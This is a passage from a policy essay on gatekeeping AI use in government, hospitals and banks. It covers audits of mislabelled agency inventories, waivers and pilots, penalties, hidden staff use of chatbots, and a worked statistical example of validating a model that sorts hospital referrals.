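Outside reviewers also have to check whether the agency's description is accurate. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not verify whether the entries in its inventory were correctly characterised. The department's later updates suggest that the problem persisted. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

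Expertise matters more for judging the test results, and it is scarce. An outside body would need a large staff to review all 3,600 federal uses well. If it reviewed only the 445 high-impact uses and the 110 that agencies had removed from that category, it would need about 93 reviewers for a year, assuming each review took two people a month, which is a guess. A government of this size could afford that. The agency would still run the tests, since it has the cases and the staff who know the right answers. The outside body would approve the plan beforehand and check the results afterwards.

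Publishing the reasons for a decision helps other agencies reuse good tests and critics find flawed ones. The published reasons should include at least the intended use, the version tested, the number of cases, the errors of each kind and the baseline. None of this information would show someone how to defraud a benefits system. Law enforcement agencies may sometimes need to keep a tool's details secret. In those cases, the gatekeeper should see the full file and the public should still see the error rates.

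The person affected by a decision needs a separate way to challenge it. OMB requires human review of decisions when appropriate, but it also states that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a refused claimant can't use the memorandum to make an agency correct a label. France goes further with a 2016 law that requires officials to tell people when an algorithm has automated a decision about them, lets the public request records of the algorithm and allows an appeal to a human, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*. Without notice, few people would know they had a reason to appeal.

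Appeals also need records. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* tells American agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. An output can become one if the agency relies on it in a decision, but staff may be allowed to destroy intermediate material once they have produced the next document. A claimant whose file contains a chatbot's summary might therefore find that nobody kept the prompt or the first draft. For high-stakes decisions, the gatekeeper should require the agency, as a condition of admission, to keep both until the time for appeal has passed.

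### Pilots and waivers

Some exceptions are necessary, because an agency can't test how officers work with a system if no officer may use it. OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. OMB gives no number for either limit. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable, and people must be able to opt out when possible.

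ICE's tool for reading and analysing licence plates shows what can go wrong. ICE had described the tool as operational since September 2025. The July 2026 inventory listed it as a pilot again, without explanation, and omitted the entries on safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". Nothing in the published record shows that ICE was reading fewer plates.

A pilot should be exempt because it produces evidence, so before the pilot begins, the agency should write down what it will measure, how many cases it will cover and when it will end. An agency that receives 10,000 claims a month could test a system on 3,000 of them in about nine days, though it would need longer to learn about rare groups or outcomes that take months to appear. If the agency hasn't reported the result by the end date, permission should lapse automatically. The agency should not be able to turn a system already in full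 use back into a pilot unless it actually reduces the system's use.

Waivers are for systems past the pilot stage. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would do more to endanger people's safety or rights than to protect them, or if it would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. The first ground is sound. For example, a hospital shouldn't have to switch off its only working alarm because the alarm lacks an appeal process. The second ground is loose enough that it could cover requirements that are merely inconvenient. The officer has to reassess the risk in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew the waiver every year.

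FedScoop found very few waivers in use after the April deadline. One of them excused a Los Alamos document-search tool from the independent review, although the Department of Energy had also classed the tool as not high-impact. This scarcity is more likely because relabelling is easier than because nearly every system complied. Relabelling a system as not high-impact removes all the requirements at once, needs no yearly renewal and avoids the system-specific risk assessment. Gatekeepers will see very few honest exceptions if a change of label is easier to get.

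By contrast, a Homeland Security directive from September 2026 allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of its requirements, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). These include bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of people's future behaviour. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer could do this with no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's limits should still apply to the minimum practices. The department's own bans have no such backing, so the officer has almost complete discretion to waive them.

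An emergency power of this kind can be reasonable if it is short. For example, the official could admit a system for 30 days after writing down why waiting would do more harm, and only someone outside the agency could extend that period. This gives officials time to deal with a flood or an epidemic, and it makes them explain their decision while people still remember the emergency.

### Penalties for wrong labels

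OMB tells agencies to stop using systems that don't comply, but it sets no penalty for giving a system the wrong label. Suppose that complying would delay a project by *c* months, that an outside auditor checks a proportion *a* of the uses that agencies have labelled as not high-impact, and that the auditor suspends a wrongly labelled system for *F* months. An agency that cared only about delay would gain from a wrong label whenever

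*aF* < *c*.

If compliance takes three months and the auditor checks one use in ten, the suspension has to last more than 30 months to remove the temptation. Checking half of the uses lowers that threshold to six months. Checking more labels is therefore better than threatening severe penalties, especially as officials seldom impose one that would wreck a popular programme. An auditor could start with the 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then excused. Checking half of those would take 55 reviews.

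Suspending a mislabelled system can also hurt disabled claimants if the system was helping them. A better penalty for a first offence is to transfer the agency's power to label its own systems to the outside reviewer for two years. The agency then loses a power it values, while claimants keep the system if it turns out to be good. An honest official who explained a doubtful case in public should not face a penalty for getting it wrong.

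### Unofficial use of barred tools

A gatekeeper can keep a tool off the approved list more easily than it can stop people from using it. In a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's rules. More than half had hidden their use or presented AI-generated work as their own. These employees did all sorts of jobs, most of them not high-stakes, but the figures may be too low because people tend to under-report breaking rules.

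Some evidence comes from professions where mistakes matter more. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 British general practitioners, led by Charlotte Blease, one in five said they had used tools such as ChatGPT in their clinical work, and more than a quarter of those had used them to suggest possible diagnoses. Few practices had a policy on the tools, so most of these doctors were not breaking a ban. The survey therefore shows demand for the tools but doesn't show whether doctors would defy a ban.

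Courts have had the same trouble with their own staff. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the Senate that their staff had used AI to help draft error-filled orders, which the judges later withdrew. An intern for Neals had used ChatGPT against his chambers' policy, and a law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity. Both judges had the authority to exclude such material from their courtrooms, but neither noticed it in his own rulings until lawyers complained.

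Hidden AI use weakens default exclusion. If an officer pastes an AI output into a report under her own name, it bypasses both testing and output checks, and nobody can appeal against it because nobody else knows it is there. Hidden use also distorts the baseline in trials. If a third of the "unaided" officers are consulting a chatbot, the trial compares the approved system with a mixture of human and AI decisions. The agency may then reject a system that would have outperformed its officers' own judgement, or credit the officers with skill that came from the chatbot.

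This is an argument against bans that nobody enforces or that offer no replacement for what they forbid. An agency can block known chatbots on its network but not on a private phone. It will probably do better if it approves a tool for the parts of the job where staff can check the output, such as finding the right page in a long file, and clearly bars it from the rest. Officers should be able to report past use without punishment so that someone can recheck the decisions, but those who conceal past use after that should face discipline. An anonymous survey every few months would show whether the rule was working.

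Approved tools make it harder to enforce limits on how staff use AI. More than three-quarters of the largest federal agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025, according to OMB official Eric Ueland. An officer who has such a chatbot for writing emails can paste a disability claim into it and ask whether to refuse the claim. The chatbot's label stays the same, and the agency's inventory won't show that anyone has used it to decide a claim.

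## Applying the rule to a general-purpose model

A frontier model can write emails, assess disability claims, summarise scan reports and draft search warrants, so it has no single intended use for which a proponent could show that it is reliable. A test of software that only reads mammograms gives the gatekeeper an error rate for its one job, but a frontier model would need a separate error rate for each of thousands of jobs. Doing well at one job is weak evidence that the model will do well at another.

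The model's answers also depend on the prompt, as in the Ontario example about an employee's productivity, so an error rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another. The supplier runs the model on its own computers and can change it without the user noticing. Newer models come out within months, often before anyone has finished testing the last one. The safety review of Penda's tool in Kenya, for example, appeared in 2026 but covered advice from GPT-4o, which was long out of date by then.

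A gatekeeper can validate each use separately, allow the model only in certain roles, or approve one version along with its planned changes. Most gatekeepers will need to do some of each.

### Validating each use

A gatekeeper who takes this approach tests one specific arrangement instead of trying to decide whether the model is reliable in general. The arrangement includes the model version, its prompt and settings, the documents it receives and the people who act on its answers. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a study should specify the intended use, how the inputs are obtained, the threshold for acting on the output, the existing process used for comparison and the clinical action that should follow.

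Fixing the prompt removes a lot of the variation. A hospital can have a program insert each patient's letter into the same prompt, so staff never phrase the question themselves. The model may still answer the same letter differently on different days, but the error rate from a large enough test includes that variation.

The test also has to suit the task. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that tests of clinical summaries cover omissions and changes in clinical meaning, since a summary can leave out an allergy even if every sentence in it is true. For a chatbot that advises patients, it recommends testing whole conversations, including whether the chatbot asks for missing information and sends people to a clinician in time. A chatbot would pass a test of single answers even if it gave good advice only to patients who already knew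 which symptoms to mention.

The main drawback is cost. The maker of a single-purpose device can validate it once and spread the expense over every customer, but a hospital that invents its own use for a general model becomes the proponent and has to pay for the test. Hospitals with similar patients could share one study if they agreed on the same version and prompt. Any hospital could also skip validation for most of what staff do with a chatbot, such as rewording a letter, because those uses are not high-stakes.

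### Admitting by role

The gatekeeper can instead limit how an output is used in the decision. In a background search, the model finds material in a file and a person reads it. As a second reader, the model reviews a case only after a person has decided it, and can do no more than send the case back for another look. When the output is the main basis of the decision, no person examines the case closely.

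These roles need different evidence. An official can check whatever a search turns up, so the remaining risk is that the search missed something. A model used as a second reader can waste time with false alarms and may make the first reader less careful, but it can't turn a right decision into a wrong one unless a person agrees with it. A model that serves as the main basis for a decision needs full validation.

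A model's role tends to change over time, though. A clinic that uses a model as a second reader may let it become the only reader after losing two nurses. Officials can also nearly always make a model's role sound minor, as American agencies did with the "principal basis" test. The gatekeeper should therefore judge the role by what people do with the output. One way to check is to add known urgent cases to the staff's work with the model's warning removed, and count how many they still catch.

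### Approving a version and its planned changes

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again, which discourages it from improving software that could get better every few months. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise future changes along with the device if the manufacturer describes them in a predetermined change control plan in its first application. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) calls these plans particularly useful for AI devices that are designed to evolve. The FDA's current guidance on them is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

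A plan must cover the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact, according to Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. For example, the maker of software that spots strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. The maker would commit to releasing the retrained version only if, on 2,000 fresh scans, it missed no more strokes and raised no more false alarms than the previous version. The maker could not use the plan to release a version that failed this test or one that did a new job, such as finding tumours.

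This works well when the manufacturer controls the changes. A company that builds a diagnostic chatbot on another company's frontier model doesn't control them, and it can't describe a successor that its supplier hasn't built yet. It could instead describe the test and ask permission to switch to any later model that passed. The FDA would probably find that too open-ended, because it expects a plan to list specific changes. But the idea is sound if the test is thorough enough to catch faults the old model never had, and gatekeepers outside medicine could adopt it now because the FDA's guidance doesn't bind them.

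### How bank supervisors treat generative models

American banks have worked under something like default exclusion for their statistical models since 2011. In a letter known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to validate their models and have independent experts challenge them. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that letter with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

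Under the revised guidance, a bank should still normally validate a model before first using it. A bank with an urgent business need may start earlier if it tells the people involved about the model's limitations and considers restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis. It should also validate models it buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. However, the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance.

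The guidance on validation excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to a footnote, such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them under its own risk practices. The guidance therefore covers an ordinary credit score used in a loan decision, but not a chatbot that recommends refusing the same loan.

The agencies had some reason to do this. An opinion piece in American Banker (2026) points out that SR 11-7 was built for deterministic statistical models, and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. The same piece sees the danger in removing the old framework without replacing it. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks must still confront the risks, even though regulators have signalled that the technology is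 moving too fast for definitive guidance. Rapid change is a good reason to drop a test that takes a year, but a model that changes every few months still needs testing, and more often than one that stays the same. As of July, the agencies had planned but not yet issued a request for information on generative AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

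On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests a form of admission by role, with controls based on the consequences of failure, the system's power to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than on how advanced the technology is. The OCC gives the good example of a simple rule-based program that can start payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

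Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. The bank may also adjust the scope and frequency of validation to account for how quickly a model changes, how its answers vary and its supplier's continuous updates. These steps are optional because the framework creates no requirements. An examiner can ask a bank for its test results, but the framework doesn't bar the bank from using a model that has none. Lending law still applies to decisions made with the model.

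### The EU's duties and their postponement

The European Union's AI Act is much closer to default exclusion. It attaches duties to uses it classes as high-risk, including many in hiring, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, its provider must set up a process for managing risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation and instructions, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. The provider must then assess whether the system complies, and monitor it once it is in use.

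The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate or require a comparison with the baseline, and for most of the listed uses the provider does the assessment itself. The Act treats changes much as the FDA does. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider described in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

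The Act also covers general-purpose models. An organisation that puts such a system to a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then help with information and technical access, but Steptoe (2026) notes an exception where the supplier expressly ruled out high-risk use. A benefits agency that ignored such a notice could have to produce a full technical file with no right to the supplier's help. In effect the agency would have to choose another supplier, which seems right, because without help it would struggle to learn how the model works or when it changes.

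These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates. The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. They will apply to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

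According to the regulation's preamble, the duties were postponed because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies could reasonably object to having to meet unfinished standards. But the duties to measure accuracy, state it and keep logs depend very little on standards, so lawmakers could have kept the original date for these and postponed only the rest. Instead, for more than a year, the Act will not require any of this evidence for high-risk uses, although laws on medical devices and personal data still apply. The regulation does give companies more freedom to test high-risk products in real conditions before sale, which could produce some of the missing evidence.

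### A hospital that wants to sort referrals

Suppose a hospital receives 2,000 letters a month in which family doctors refer patients to its specialists. About 5 per cent are urgent, for example because the symptoms suggest cancer. Nurses sort the letters, and an audit has found that they put 3 per cent of the urgent ones in the routine queue, where patients wait for months. The hospital wants a frontier model to do the sorting. (All the figures are invented.)

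It first describes the intended use, which is to mark typed letters about adults as urgent or routine, using a named version of the model and a fixed prompt. It defines a miss as an urgent letter that the model marks as routine. It also limits false alarms to 10 per cent of routine letters, the nurses' rate, because otherwise a model could pass by marking every letter urgent.

The hospital then wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model misses fewer than 3 per cent of urgent letters. If it tests *n* urgent letters and allows *c* misses, a model that really misses 3 per cent must have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing:

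Σ C(*n*, *k*) 0.03ᵏ 0.97ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05, adding up from *k* = 0 to *c*.

With 300 urgent letters, such a model would miss nine on average. The chance that it would miss three or fewer is 2.0 per cent, and the chance that it would miss four or fewer is 5.2 per cent, so the hospital can allow at most three misses. Finding 300 urgent letters takes about 6,000 referrals, or three months' post.

This test can wrongly exclude good models. A model that misses only 1 per cent of urgent letters, a third of the nurses' rate, would have about a 35 per cent chance of missing four or more out of 300, and the hospital would then exclude it.

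| Urgent letters | Referrals needed | Months of post | Misses allowed | Chance of failing a model that misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 63% |
| 300 | 6,000 | 3 | 3 | 35% |
| 600 | 12,000 | 6 | 10 | 4% |

Doubling the sample from 300 to 600 nearly removes the problem, but it delays the use of a good model. Nurses miss three urgent letters a month and a good model would miss one, so if the model is good, each extra month of testing means two more missed letters. The hospital can reduce that loss by planning two tests in advance. It tests the model on 300 letters first and, if the model fails, tests it again on 600 new letters. A model as bad as the nurses would pass one or the other 4.8 per cent of the time, which is still within the limit. A model that misses 1 per cent would pass the first test, after three months, about two times in three, and would fail both tests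 only 1.5 per cent of the time.

Somebody also has to decide which letters were really urgent. The nurses' own sorting can't be the standard, because every urgent letter they missed would count as routine. Specialists would have to read the letters without seeing how the nurses or the model sorted them, which takes 300 hours for 6,000 letters at three minutes each. Using last year's letters avoids the months of waiting, but specialists would still have to read them. Later diagnoses help only a little, since a letter about a suspicious lump was urgent even if the lump turned out to be harmless.

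### A silent trial and a smaller role

Old letters can't show how the model handles incoming ones, which may include a new form or badly scanned pages. In a silent trial, the nurses sort incoming letters as usual and the model sorts the same letters, but nobody acts on its answers, so no patient is at risk.

That comparison can change whether the model passes. Suppose the nurses miss nine of 300 urgent letters and the model misses three different ones. The model has met its limit, but if the two were equally good, a split of the twelve misses at least this favourable to the model would occur 7.3 per cent of the time, so the trial falls short of 95 per cent confidence. The original test treated the nurses' 3 per cent miss rate as exact, although it came from an audit with its own margin of error. If there were 600 urgent letters, and the nurses missed 18 and the model six different ones, the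 figure would drop to 1.1 per cent and the model would pass both tests.

A silent trial also takes less reading. Specialists need to read only the letters that the nurses and the model sorted differently, because letters sorted identically can't affect which of the two misses fewer. But a silent trial can't show how the nurses will behave once they see the model's answers, so the hospital should begin live use in one department.

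The hospital might get most of the benefit by using the model only as a second reader. The model would check the letters that nurses had marked as routine, and a nurse would reread any it flagged. Over three months, those letters would include nine urgent ones and about 5,130 routine ones. If the model flagged six of the nine urgent letters and 5 per cent of the routine ones, nurses would reread about 263 letters, roughly three a day. If they recognised the six as urgent, the miss rate would fall from 3 per cent to 1 per cent.

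The evidence needed is also much easier to get. The model caught six of the nurses' nine misses, but that sample is so small that its true catch rate might be as low as 35 per cent. Even then, the miss rate would fall from 3 per cent to about 2 per cent. A model that failed the main test with four or five misses could still be very useful here. The chief risk is that nurses read less carefully because they expect the model to catch their mistakes. If it kept catching two-thirds of them, the nurses' own miss rate would have to treble, to 9 per cent, before patients were worse off. That is unlikely in the first month but more likely after two years, so the hospital should keep measuring the nurses' miss rate.

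### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose the model misses six of 600 urgent letters in a test, and the hospital lets it sort the letters. Eight months later, the supplier announces a replacement. The test result applies only to the old version, even if the supplier says the update is minor. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* recommends judging an update by its effect on the whole system's behaviour, not by the proportion of the model's parameters that changed.

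The hospital can test the new version on the 12,000 letters it has already used, since it knows the right answers. Suppose the new version catches four of the six urgent letters that the old one missed, but misses twelve that the old one caught. It then misses 14 in total, which is over the limit of ten. The versions differ on 16 urgent letters, and the new one is wrong on twelve of them. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this bad for the new one would occur 3.8 per cent of the time. The hospital should refuse the update, even if the new version scores higher on every public benchmark.

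The stored letters become a less reliable test with reuse, since each new version or prompt that the hospital tries on them has another chance to pass by luck. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes an acceptance gate to block false improvements in model updates, cites earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues on how to reuse test data safely. The simplest protection is to replace some of the letters every few months. Specialists again need to read only the new letters on which the versions disagree, which a paper cited in *BRIDGE* calls "pay only for disagreement". If the versions differ on 2 per cent of 12,000 letters, specialists spend 12 hours reading instead of 600.

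Comparing each version only with the one before it is risky, though. Five updates in a row could each add 0.4 percentage points to the miss rate, too little for any single comparison to detect, and together raise it from 1 per cent back to the nurses' 3 per cent. Every version should therefore also have to meet the original limit.

All of this works only if the hospital knows about the change and can refuse it. Its contract should require notice of every update and keep the old version available for, say, six months. The hospital can also send the same 200 letters to the model every night, because a sudden shift in the answers would suggest that something had changed. It needs enough nurses who still sort letters regularly to take over if the supplier withdraws the old version and the new one fails.

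The gatekeeper can write all this into the original approval, as the FDA does with change control plans. A new version that passes the comparison and meets the limit could then go into use after a short silent trial, without a new application. Using the model for a new group of patients, such as children, would still require an application.

### Whether validation will always lag

Some people think validation is hopeless because models change so quickly. A six-month test may finish just as the supplier replaces the model, and the EU had to postpone its duties partly because the standards took too long to write. On this view, a gatekeeper must either admit untested models or settle for permanently outdated ones.

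The second option is often quite good. The hospital catches two more urgent letters a month when it moves from its nurses to a model that misses 1 per cent. If a successor would miss 0.7 per cent, the hospital misses an average of 0.3 more urgent letters for each month it spends testing the successor. Delay therefore matters much more before the first approval than afterwards, and for that first approval the hospital can use stored letters or start by using the model as a second reader. An old model is a poor choice only if its successors are far better at the task or the supplier won't keep it running.

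Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a broader case for speeding up the testing. They expect AI to improve quickly but think that human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They start their analysis from such bottlenecks. If clinical trials slow down new drugs, for example, they ask whether simulations or different regulation could make testing faster. They also criticise defending existing arrangements for their own sake, and cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. That criticism applies to a gatekeeper who keeps a slow test because it is familiar.

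Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had produced. These early tests covered only one field, and the researchers plan to repeat them with better models, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. If the gap is general, a gatekeeper can infer little from a model's rapid gains in mathematics or programming about whether it can advise a court on where a child should live.

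It would also mean that faster testing helps least on the tasks that need it most. When success is easy to verify, a gatekeeper can test a new version in an afternoon, or check each output and skip the test. On open-ended tasks, experts are slow and often disagree, as they did over the research proposals in *TASTE*. Sorting referrals falls in between, since a specialist can usually judge a letter in three minutes. For that kind of work, faster tests and smaller roles can close most of the gap.

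A parole board that wants to predict reconviction within two years would have to wait two years for live test results, however fast the model is. It can run each new model on old files but, as with bail scores, it knows the outcomes only for the people it released. The board should therefore use the model only to find documents in the file, which members can read for themselves.
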